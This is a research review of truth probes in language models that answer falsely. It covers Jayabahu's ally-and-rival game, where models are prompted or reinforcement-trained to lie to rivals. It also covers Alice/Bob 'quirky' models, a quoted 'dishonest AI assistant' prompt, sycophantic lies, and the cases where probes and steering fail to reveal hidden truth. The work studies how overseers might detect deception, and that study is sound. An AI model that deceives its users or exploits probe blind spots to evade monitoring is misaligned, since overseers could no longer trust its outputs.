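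The two names lead to different predictions once the instructions call for wrong answers. With two options per question, the assigned answer is then always the opposite of the true one. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random question whose first option is correct, and s₀ its score on a random question whose first option is wrong. Counting ties as one half,

AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

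The first option is now the assigned answer exactly when it is wrong, so s₀ and s₁ change places:

AUROC for the assigned answer = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

One of the two scores is higher or they tie, so the two AUROCs add up to exactly one. If the probe scores 0.1 as a detector of truth, it scores 0.9 as a detector of the assigned answer, which is the same observation described another way. Jayabahu checked 751 combinations of model and layer and found that the sum never differed from one by more than rounding error. This confirms only that the code works, because the labels guarantee the sum whatever the model does.

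The identity doesn't determine what a particular probe follows, or imply that the model has separate directions for truth and for the assigned answer. A probe fitted on honest answers may follow the truth everywhere, and some of Jayabahu's probes mostly did.

### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu used a small game to separate the two labels. The system prompt contains a secret, for example that an "access flag" is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite.

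The user's message also gives a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and asks for a single letter. Jayabahu drew a new code for every trial, so the letter the model should output was almost uncorrelated with the value it should report. Without the code, a probe might succeed by detecting which character the model was about to output.

The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials only and another on ally and rival trials together, using the secret as the label for both, and scored them on held-out rival trials. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families.

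Some models deceived rivals because the system prompt told them to. Others learned to through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn reward. A truthful answer to an ally earned +1 and a false one −1, while a false answer to a rival earned +1.5 and a truthful one −2. These rewards were flawed because a model that lied to everyone would still average (−1 + 1.5)/2 = +0.25. With the letter codes and the original settings, only Gemma learned to lie to rivals reliably while telling allies the truth. Qwen2.5-14B ended up lying to both until Jayabahu changed the rewards so that lying to everyone lost points.

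### Near zero and perfect on the same activations

The main result comes from Gemma-2-9B after reinforcement learning, when it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 across three training runs, meaning it ranked almost every pair of rival trials backwards. The probe fitted on both ally and rival trials ranked every pair correctly from the same activations, with an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

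| Model and how it came to deceive | Rival trials answered falsely | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger training steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded, corrected rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
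| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The reversal happens late in the network. In Gemma, the ally-fitted probe still read the secret correctly at layer 16 of 42 and began to fail around layers 24 to 26, so a researcher who examined only the middle layers would have missed the failure.

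The probe fitted on both kinds of trial differs from the ally-fitted probe by more than a flipped sign. The secret equals the assigned answer on ally trials and is its opposite on rival trials, so a flipped probe would be right about rivals and wrong about allies. No weighted sum of "assigned answer" and "speaker is a rival" gives the secret in all four combinations, so the probe fitted on both needs another feature of the activations. In four of the rewarded models, the two fitted directions were 54 to 58 degrees apart at the final layer, while a flipped direction would be 180 degrees away. Detecting the speaker's role wouldn't help either, because every scored trial had a rival in it.

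In the last two rows of the table, the ally-fitted probes mostly followed the truth instead of inverting, even though Jayabahu had fitted them in the same way as the others. The models in these rows told allies the truth but gave every rival the same value, whatever the secret was, so about half their answers to rivals were false by chance. The assigned answer on those trials was still the opposite of the secret, so a probe that followed it would have scored near zero here as well.

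Reliability with both allies and rivals is a better guide to whether an ally-fitted probe inverts than how often the model lies. Wherever a model told the truth to at least 98% of allies and lied to at least 99% of rivals, the final-layer probe scored 0.056 or less. In a version of the game without letter codes, an instructed Mistral model also lied to every rival, but the probe still scored 0.970, although this model told allies the truth only 53% of the time. The instructed Gemma model shows that reliability with both audiences isn't necessary for inversion. When a model plays perfectly, it always gives the assigned answer, so these trials can't show whether an inverted probe follows the instruction or the model's upcoming output.

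The same issue undermined a more dramatic finding. On Llama-3.1-8B without letter codes, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 after reinforcement learning but between 0.985 and 0.998 when a prompt asked for deception. The instructed model lied on only 73.5% of rival trials, so this difference doesn't show that training teaches a model to hide the truth in a way that instructions don't. In other families, Jayabahu found eight pairs in which the rewarded and instructed models both played perfectly, and the probe scored 0.000 on all sixteen models.

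### A precedent in the word "not"

Jayabahu acknowledges that the general objection isn't new. Mallen and colleagues had already raised it for models trained to err when "Bob" appears in the prompt. The closest parallel, in Jayabahu's view, is *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), which explains why probes fitted on statements such as "Paris is in France" often fail on statements such as "Paris is not in Australia". Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, set out the underlying model, which approximates a statement's activations as

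**x** ≈ **μ** + τ**g** + τp**q**

Here **μ** is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction **g** tracks truth in general. The direction **q** tracks truth in affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones.

In affirmative statements p is always +1, so the average difference between true and false ones is 2(**g** + **q**). A difference-of-means probe fitted on them therefore points along **g** + **q**. In negated statements the difference between true and false is 2(**g** − **q**), and the probe's average gap between them is

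(**g** + **q**)·2(**g** − **q**) = 2(|**g**|² − |**q**|²)

The gap is negative whenever **q** is longer than **g**. Fitting on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels **q** and leaves **g**.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Between layers 4 and 10, probes that classified affirmative statements about cities almost perfectly had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. By layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about a third. After that, the general direction accounted for the larger share, and the probes began to work on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction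 account describes a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar progression across models. Probes fitted on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The paper attributes the difference to capability, but it probed one layer per model, so some of the difference could also come from how far each model had processed the statement by that layer.

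For the ally and rival game, let p be +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. Then τp is the assigned answer and **q** is the direction that tracks it. Suppose **g** has length 1, **q** has length 3, and the two are perpendicular. A probe along **g** + **q** gives an average gap between true and false of 2(1 + 9) = 20 on ally trials and 2(1 − 9) = −16 on rival trials. The component that tracks truth is the same size in both cases. On this model, a reversed score means that the assigned answer affects the activations more than the truth does, but it doesn't show that the truth is missing from them. (Jayabahu used logistic regression, so the arithmetic is only a guide.) The assigned answer also differs from polarity in depth, since polarity dominates early layers and then fades, while the assigned answer becomes dominant close to the output.

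### Refitted and frozen probes

A second problem is that when researchers fit a new probe for each condition they compare, such as each prompt, the scores can differ because the activations changed or because the probe did. Jayabahu tested this with 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, given to the same Llama-3.1-8B model without letter codes. Probes refitted on each wording's ally trials scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on one reference wording and applied unchanged to the other 14, scored from 0.875 to 1.000.

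The refitted and frozen probes disagreed most under the most forceful instruction, which told the model to lie on every request from a rival without exception. The refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. With a slightly weaker wording, the refitted probe scored 1.000. This instability isn't very surprising, because each activation vector has 4,096 entries and the probe was fitted on only about 350 ally trials. Many directions separate those trials perfectly, and a small change in the data can change which one the fit produces.

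Freezing a probe solves only part of the problem. Jayabahu also fitted directions on both kinds of trial with the secret stated, then tested them on a version in which the model had to work the secret out. On one model the score fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. A comparison that reports only one of these scores is easy to misread, because a frozen probe tests whether one fixed direction keeps its meaning, while a refitted probe tests whether any direction carries the information.

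The choice of fitting prompts matters just as much for probes meant to detect deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to tell whether Gemma-2-9B had been prompted to be honest or deceptive while producing the same factual statement. The pair of prompts used for fitting explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer. On one benchmark of lying under pressure, the standard pair gave an AUROC of 0.374. A pair written about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697, although the researchers picked the best pair after seeing the results. Both probes scored the same responses, so the improvement came entirely from changing the probe. Jayabahu cites the 0.374 as the kind of result that leads people to talk of hidden truth, but doesn't claim that aliasing caused it.

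Older evidence that lying reverses a model's representation of truth also looks less clear. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) had LLaMA-2-70b-chat judge simple statements under an honest or a lying prompt. They fitted probes to its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. After about layer 23, many probes fitted under the honest prompt were much less accurate under the lying one, some as low as 10%, and probes fitted under the lying prompt pointed the opposite way. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates the truth and then negates its representation. But probes that tracked the upcoming answer would produce the same pattern, because a true statement goes with the output "True" under the honest prompt and "False" under the lying one. Copying activations from honest runs into layers 19 to 23 of the lying model raised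 its accuracy from 2% to 63%. This shows that these layers affect the answer, which is compatible with both explanations.

Long and colleagues refitted probes with the instructed output as the label and could predict that output under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed output is the opposite of the truth, so swapping the labels and reversing the sign of the weights gives a truth probe with the same accuracy. The result therefore doesn't show whether the probe reads the truth or the instructed output.

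Some of the difference between conditions comes from the activations. Jayabahu found that from layer 16 onwards, changing the wording moved the activations more on rival trials than on ally trials. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) compared truth directions with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two directions were almost perpendicular in early layers and closer in middle layers, but never coincided. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. Their measurement also has an aliasing problem. For each statement, they subtracted the activations of a model told to give the false verdict from those of a model told to give the true one, so the result includes the assigned answer as well as the truth.

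### How far the recovered direction goes

The probe fitted on both kinds of trial used about 700 examples, half of them labelled rival trials, while the ally-fitted probe used about 350. Jayabahu didn't compare the probes on equal amounts of data, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The rival trials are the more likely cause, because adding only ally trials would have left the two labels identical. But an overseer who has never caught a model lying couldn't fit a probe this way, because they would have no labelled lies.

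Fitting a probe on varied data also doesn't guarantee a truth direction, because the result depends on how the researcher labels the data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to pretend to be dishonest. Like an opposite-day prompt, this makes false statements the expected ones, and they labelled the true statements as lies. Probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on these labels, barely above chance. A probe fitted on all their datasets together did well on every one, which they present as evidence for a general truth direction. However, that probe had to give the higher score to true statements under ordinary prompts and to false ones under the dishonest prompt. It therefore detects something closer to whether a statement is what the prompt calls for than to whether it is literally true.

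Jayabahu's most serious limitation is that the prompt states the secret. A probe that recovers it at the last token may only be reading a copy of the words "set to 1" that the model has carried forward. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts in which the model has to infer the secret. In one, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21. The "overflow bit" is 1 if P holds fewer items than Q, so the secret is 0. Other prompts swap the quantities or the rule.

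On an instructed Gemma model, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, but it decoded a stated secret by layer 4. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes already decoded perfectly which queue was larger and which rule applied. That the answer itself appeared so late is good evidence that the model did not simply copy it. A frozen probe also transferred to prompts with different subjects and wording, with an AUROC of 0.984 at its best layer.

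One control for this test reproduced perfect aliasing without any deception. Jayabahu fitted a probe using only the "more than" rule, so the secret always matched which quantity was larger. The probe scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 on prompts with the opposite rule.

The inferred secret is still a weaker test of the main claim. The Gemma model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and gave allies the right answer 73.3% of the time. Its ally-fitted probe's score never fell below 0.374, and the lowest score for the equivalent probe on an instructed Qwen model was 0.285. Three attempts to train a model to deceive reliably with reinforcement learning failed. A model that always lies to rivals, an ally-fitted score near zero and a perfect recovered score therefore occur together only when the prompt reveals the secret.

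Steering results also cast doubt on whether the model uses the recovered direction to decide what to say. If it did, adding that direction to its activations should change its answers. On the main Gemma policy, doses up to 1.35 times the typical length of the activation vector made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Steering had more effect on the instructed Gemma model, especially with the ally-fitted direction, which ranked the truth backwards. When the secret was 1, steering at layer 32 produced shares of truthful answers to rivals that ranged from 37% to 52% with the recovered direction and from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted one.

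This fits the idea that the ally-fitted direction lies closer to the answer the model is preparing, but doesn't prove it, because the same push on every trial can bias a model towards answering 1 without affecting how it handles the truth. Jayabahu also removed the recovered direction, and the model's behaviour didn't change. But a new probe could still read the secret perfectly from what remained, so the test can't show whether the model uses that information. Ying and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers on average, whereas their general direction slightly reduced it.

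### The debater who argues for Sydney

Suppose a researcher fits a probe on neutral geography questions and then applies it to debaters who all have to defend wrong answers. The probe's AUROC is 0.05 for truth and 0.95 for the assigned answer, and in the transcript about Australia, Sydney scores higher than Canberra. The probe may be detecting what the model is supposed to say. That explanation is simpler than supposing that arguing for Sydney made the model lose track of the capital, or that the model was concealing it, and the scores don't favor either of those alternatives over it.

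Fitting a probe only on debaters who defend wrong answers doesn't help, because the assigned answer with its sign flipped would again be indistinguishable from the truth, as it would be with CCS. The fitting data need to include both debaters assigned right answers and debaters assigned wrong ones. Many consultancy experiments already provide both, because they run each question once for each side. The probe can then be fitted on some questions and scored on others. Jayabahu's experiments used single-letter answers, and whether the method works on pages of argument is not yet known.

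If such a probe scored Canberra above Sydney while the model argued for Sydney, the activations would contain information that separates the right answer from the wrong one. That would be less impressive if the information could have come from the prompt. In the debates about stories, the debater has the text in its prompt, so a probe might find a retained copy of the relevant passage, much as it might find a copy of the access flag. An opponent's speech naming Canberra could also supply the answer. The test is better when the prompt mentions the capital only as one of the two options, because the model then has to supply the link to Australia itself. Even then, recovering the answer wouldn't show that the model believes it. The main Gemma policy carried a perfectly readable secret, but pushing its activations along the recovered direction changed almost none of its answers.

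## Whether the correct answer stays readable when a model answers falsely

Several groups have looked for the correct answer inside models that answer falsely, and they usually find it. They mostly used questions whose answers the prompt doesn't state. A probe fitted on honest answers can often read the correct answer in the middle layers. Closer to the output, that probe becomes unreliable, even where a newly fitted probe still works.

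### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

Much of this work starts from the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, which answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a particular mistake when it contains the name Bob. The researchers built 12 datasets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight base models on each, producing 96 models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

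Bob agrees with Alice on some statements and disagrees on others. In the addition dataset, he accepts a sum only when its first digit is one too high. He calls "22 + 59 = 91" true and "22 + 59 = 81" false, but he agrees with Alice that "22 + 59 = 84" is false. In another dataset, he assumes that the largest city in a region is its capital. Flipping the sign of a probe for Bob's answers wouldn't give a truth probe, because it would be wrong wherever he agrees with Alice. These datasets are therefore a cleaner test than the ally and rival game.

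Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on prompts that named Alice and applied them to prompts that named Bob. An overseer couldn't pick the layer that works best for Bob, because that would take labelled lies, so they picked it using only Alice's questions. If A(l) is a probe's AUROC on new Alice questions at layer l, and A_max is the best score at any layer, they took the earliest layer where

A(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (A_max − 0.5)

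If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that reaches 0.88. The researchers didn't choose this rule entirely independently of the results for Bob, since they adopted it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better than late ones in these same models.

They reported the results as the *performance gap recovered*:

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the hardest test, the researchers fitted probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79. The floor was 0.53, from a final-layer probe fitted to Bob's answers on his own prompts, and the ceiling was 0.87, from a final-layer probe fitted to correct answers on Alice's prompts. All three scores measure how well a probe detects the correct answer, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap between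 floor and ceiling.

| Probing method | Alice to Bob | Easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression on the last prompt token | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means on the last prompt token | 76% | 69% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

When Mallen and colleagues fitted the label-free methods on all the questions, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap and PCA 36%, despite the advantage of being able to use Bob's hard questions without anyone knowing the answers. Salience could explain this, since adding Bob's questions also adds another set of consistent answers for the search to find. But the label-free methods rarely switched to the model's output when they moved from Alice's questions to Bob's. Their performance on Alice's questions was also a good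 guide to their performance on Bob's, which was much less true of the probes fitted with labels.

The gap measure is unreliable when a model hasn't learned Bob's mistakes properly. On the question about capitals, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so a probe only slightly below the floor scored −103%. The averages in the table are less affected, because the researchers averaged the AUROCs before calculating the ratio. Varied wording was a more worrying problem. On Mistral-7B, replacing the single question template with a mixture lowered the average recovery across methods from 63% to 41%, although logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

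The results depended heavily on the layer. Probes fitted on Alice's prompts mostly kept reading the correct answer for Bob in the middle layers, but in later layers some of them switched to what the model was about to output, as the ally-fitted probes did in Jayabahu's game. The correct answer was still readable at the final layer, where a new probe fitted on Bob's prompts with the correct labels reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's prompts.

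Probes were also tested in the other direction. Those fitted to Bob's answers on his own prompts did not start following the model's correct output when applied to Alice's prompts. Bob's mistakes therefore seem to stay readable, at least partly, while the model answers truthfully. This makes it harder to argue that when a probe reads an answer that differs from the output, that answer must be what the model really thinks.

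### What an instruction to lie changes, and at which layer

Fine-tuning may have created the two sets of answers that the probes detected, whereas most debaters only receive an instruction. Long and colleagues asked models to judge whether statements were true under three different prompts. The truthful prompt told the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly, and the neutral prompt only asked for an assessment. The deceptive prompt began "You are a dishonest AI assistant and must always be deceptive" and asked for an incorrect assessment. The statements covered six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and included negated versions and pairs joined by "and" or "or". The researchers also used number comparisons and two larger, noisier collections of claims.

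They concluded that all seven models they tested readily follow the deceptive instruction, but their results are more mixed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97% correct on simple affirmative statements under the neutral prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, while Mistral-7B was still 92% correct. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct was 16% correct on affirmative statements but 44% correct on negated ones, so it answered falsely on only slightly more than half of the negated statements.

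The probing experiments used this Gemma model and the smaller Llama. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and instruction to predict the *instructed output* from the activations just before the answer. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed output for a true statement is "False", so it differs from the truth, and for negated statements it often differed from Gemma's actual answer too.

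In Llama, a probe designed to cope with negation was 52% to 53% accurate at layer 8 and 80% to 85% accurate at layer 15, whichever instruction the model had received. In Gemma, accuracy was still 53% to 54% at layer 14 and reached 83% to 85% at layer 21. Under the deceptive prompt it then peaked at 87% at layer 24 and fell to 75% by layer 32, while under the truthful prompt it stayed at 86%. (The layer-by-layer figures for Gemma end there, ten layers before the output, and the final layer is where Jayabahu's probes were almost completely reversed.)

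Predicting the instructed output is different from reading the truth. But the two labels are opposites under the deceptive prompt, so the accuracies still support the claim by Long and colleagues that factual information survives the instruction. The researchers also suggest that later layers use this information to select the opposite word, which is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by intervening on the activations.

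To find out which layers the instruction affects, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called *features*, chosen from many thousands of learned ones. They averaged the features over all statements under each instruction and compared the averages. Truthful and neutral prompts produced nearly the same averages at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 80% of active features in common. With the deceptive prompt, both measures dropped sharply between layers 10 and 16 in Llama, and the change in Gemma was largest at about layer 21. Some individual features turned almost completely on or off depending on the prompt. For example, one at layer 16 of Llama was active almost exclusively under the truthful prompt.

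These shifts are averages over all statements, so they include any change the instruction makes to true and false statements alike. That kind of change cancels out when "Canberra" is compared with "Sydney". The features could therefore change a great deal without affecting how well a probe separates right answers from wrong ones.

Other experiments with lying models put the change at different depths:

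| Model | What changes when it answers falsely | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70b-chat, Campbell and colleagues | Accuracy of some honest-fitted probes goes from about 90% to about 10% | Around 23 of 80 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Long and colleagues | Average features move away from those under the truthful prompt | 10 to 16 of 32 | 31–50% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Long and colleagues | Same measure, largest change | About 21 of 42 | 50% |
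| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded, Jayabahu | Ally-fitted probe begins to fail | 24 to 26 of 42 | 57–62% |

The rows report different kinds of measurements. For example, Campbell and colleagues probed individual attention heads, and the Long rows don't involve honest-fitted probes. Still, the rows give little support for a fixed rule such as "use the layer a third of the way up". The two Gemma rows show fairly similar depths, which may mean the depth depends more on the model than on how it came to lie, but two results are weak evidence.

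The best layer also depends on what a probe is meant to detect. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tested probes that separate deceptive from honest responses, rather than true from false statements. The probes were fitted on prompts that instructed the model to deceive, then tested on deceptive responses it gave without being instructed to. They performed at chance at layers 20 and 25 but were 87% accurate at layer 35, so the middle layers that worked well for Mallen and colleagues would have been a poor choice here.

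### General directions and specific ones

Even at a well-chosen layer, a probe can fail on an unfamiliar kind of falsehood. Ying and colleagues propose that models have many truth directions, some of which work for nearly every kind of statement and others for only one. They wrote true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe fitted on any one of these five types worked well on the other four. The same probes performed close to chance on sycophantic lies, where a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user.

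Of these experiments, the sycophancy test comes closest to assigning the model an answer. The researchers first asked the model a science question with no extra context. They then asked it again, this time with an introduction in which a user claimed expertise and named an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its first answer to the user's, which happened in 8.5% of cases. They paired each lie with a case where the same user named the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell the two apart by detecting agreement.

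To isolate the directions, they fitted a probe on all the datasets together, removed its direction from the activations and fitted another, repeating this five times. Each new direction still separated true statements from false ones well across the datasets. After they also removed directions that only some datasets shared, a probe fitted on a single dataset still worked on that dataset but was near chance on most others. So this model has no single truth direction, and a probe fitted on one kind of statement will usually combine general and specific directions.

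Ying and colleagues found that they could predict how well a probe would transfer from the geometry of the weights. Let **w**_A be a probe fitted on one dataset, **w**_B a probe fitted on another, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations in the second dataset. Their measure is

(**w**_A · Σ**w**_B) / √[(**w**_A · Σ**w**_A)(**w**_B · Σ**w**_B)]

Unlike ordinary cosine similarity, this measure gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. For example, two probes might have weights **w**_A = (1, 3) and **w**_B = (1, −3), with activations that have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem to point in nearly opposite directions. The weighted version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because almost all the variation in the data lies along the axis where they agree. Across pairs of datasets,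 the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%.

The 98% is less surprising than it looks. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the second dataset, since it divides the covariance of the scores by the product of their standard deviations. The second probe is nearly perfect on its own dataset, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will do well there too. Simulations by Ying and colleagues on artificial data gave similarly high figures, which suggests that this is a general property of linear probes. The result does show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two probes have nothing in common. But an overseer couldn't use the measure to check a probe on debates, because calculating it requires a second probe fitted on labelled debates.

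Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes fitted on the factual types of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they haven't shown that the change in geometry causes the change in behaviour. This matters for debates because debaters are nearly always chat models.

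### A probe fitted on facts and read on advocacy

A researcher who fits a probe on encyclopaedic facts and applies it to debaters is relying on the general part of what the probe has learned. Suppose the probe points along **g** + **e**, where **g** is a general truth direction and **e** works only for encyclopaedic statements. In advocacy, let truth move the activations along **g** + **a**, where **a** is specific to advocacy. Take the three directions as perpendicular, and suppose that **g** has length 0.3 and the others length 1. With the convention of ±1 for true and false, the average gap on encyclopaedic statements is

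2(0.3² + 1²) = 2.18

and on advocacy it is

2 × 0.3² = 0.18

The gap shrinks by a factor of twelve, although truth shifts the activations by the same distance in both settings. With ordinary noise, the probe's AUROC could fall from near 1 to not much above 0.5. A score near chance on debates is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer represents the correct answer.

None of these experiments tested advocacy, which may be closer to plain facts than sycophancy is. Appending "The capital of Australia is Canberra." to the transcript should help, because the probe then reads a statement like those it was fitted on, even if the text before it is very different. Adding sycophantic lies or other varied falsehoods to the fitting data might also help. Ying and colleagues recommend the most diverse data possible, but warn that the probe could still miss a new kind of deception.

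### Decoded, decoded by one probe, and used

Researchers often describe a successful probe by saying that the model "still represents the truth". This can mean that the correct answer is decodable in each setting:

for every context there is a **w** that separates right answers from wrong ones

or, more demandingly, that one fixed probe decodes it everywhere:

there is a **w** that separates right answers from wrong ones in every context

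Long and colleagues refitted their probe for each instruction, so their experiments can show only that some probe reads the correct answer under each instruction, not that one fixed probe reads it under all of them. Showing that a fixed probe exists would still not show that anyone could find it without labelled lies. Mallen and colleagues came close to finding one that way, recovering 89% of the gap from Alice's prompts alone, but Jayabahu needed labelled rival trials to get probes that worked for rivals.

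Neither statement implies that the model uses the information to produce its answer. Mallen and colleagues tested this by reflecting the activations **x** across a probe's direction:

**x**′ = **x** − 2[**w**·(**x** − **μ**)]**w**

Here **w** has length 1 and **μ** is the average activation, so a score 3 above average becomes 3 below. If Bob's answers depended on that direction, reflecting along it should change them. Reflecting along difference-of-means directions affected the output far more than reflecting along those from logistic regression. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where the difference-of-means probes transferred best. The researchers suggest that the altered activations may simply have disrupted later layers, which makes a weak effect hard to interpret.

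Ying and colleagues also found small steering effects. On average, directions specific to one dataset raised the log of the ratio between the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer by 0.05, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.05. The general directions lowered the log ratio by 0.07. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general ones, so specificity alone doesn't make a direction useful. All the questions were factual, which favours directions that came from factual statements.

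Campbell and colleagues had much more control over the answers, but used a blunter method. They copied the outputs of 46 attention heads, 0.9% of the total, from an honest run into a lying one. This raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4% to 83%, and on the five other topics the altered model was 40% to 72% accurate. The copied outputs carry everything that differs between the runs, including the instruction to be honest, so the result shows where the lie takes effect but doesn't show that the model relies on a truth direction there.

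*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, again using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under the deceptive prompt. At layer 20, a general truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing that direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers, while removing a random set of 16 features changed 0.7%. The model does use something along this direction, but most of its answers stayed the same without it.

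They also split the direction into features and removed 16 at a time. Removing the 16 most aligned with the probe changed about 6% of answers. They then removed 16 that were aligned with the probe and also had a strong effect on the model's output, according to its gradients. This changed about 12% of answers, even though it moved the probe's score less than a third as far. So a researcher can't tell from a probe's weights which parts of it affect the model's answers.

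Removing the second set of features didn't make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These totals imply that at least 70 of the 86 were true statements that the model had originally answered correctly, despite the instruction. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features supply evidence for answering "True", so removing them pushes every answer towards "False".

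Their counts also show that there was little lying to explain. Before the intervention, the model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, whether they were true or not. Yet it still had a direction that separated true from false statements almost perfectly and influenced its answer.

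## Readings that change with the side being argued

Debaters argue over several turns, so by the end their context contains pages of text about the question, much of it their own, in addition to any instruction to answer falsely. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a truth direction through whole conversations, including one in which two copies of a model argue with each other. On questions about the topic under discussion, the direction often ended up scoring wrong answers above correct ones.

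### A probe trained on opposite day

The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. The researchers had a language model write yes–no questions and rewrite each one so the opposite answer was correct, which made "yes" and "no" correct equally often. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions matched the topic of one conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

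To take a reading, they added a question to the end of the conversation as a user message, put "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply, and recorded the activations at that one word. They repeated this with the other answer. Because the researchers supply the reply, they can score the answer the model would have given and also the one it wouldn't. They fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions, kept the rest for testing, and summarised the scores as a margin:

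margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, aᵢ⁺ is the correct answer to question qᵢ and aᵢ⁻ is the wrong one. The margin is the gap between the correct and wrong answers' scores, as with Canberra and Sydney, added up over many questions. If the correct answers to two questions score 2 and 1, and the wrong ones score −1 and 0.5, the margin is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. A negative margin means that wrong answers score higher overall. It doesn't show how many questions have reversed, because one large gap can outweigh several small ones.

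Lampinen and colleagues fitted the first probe only on questions with no conversation before them, then tested it after a short script. In the script, the user announces "Today is opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model then gives two example answers, placing the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica and claiming that the Earth is larger than the sun. The probe separated correct from wrong answers much less clearly after the announcement alone, and it scored the wrong answers higher once the examples were included. A direction fitted on ethical questions also reversed, and both reversals appeared in a different model, Qwen3 14B, although the results were noisier.

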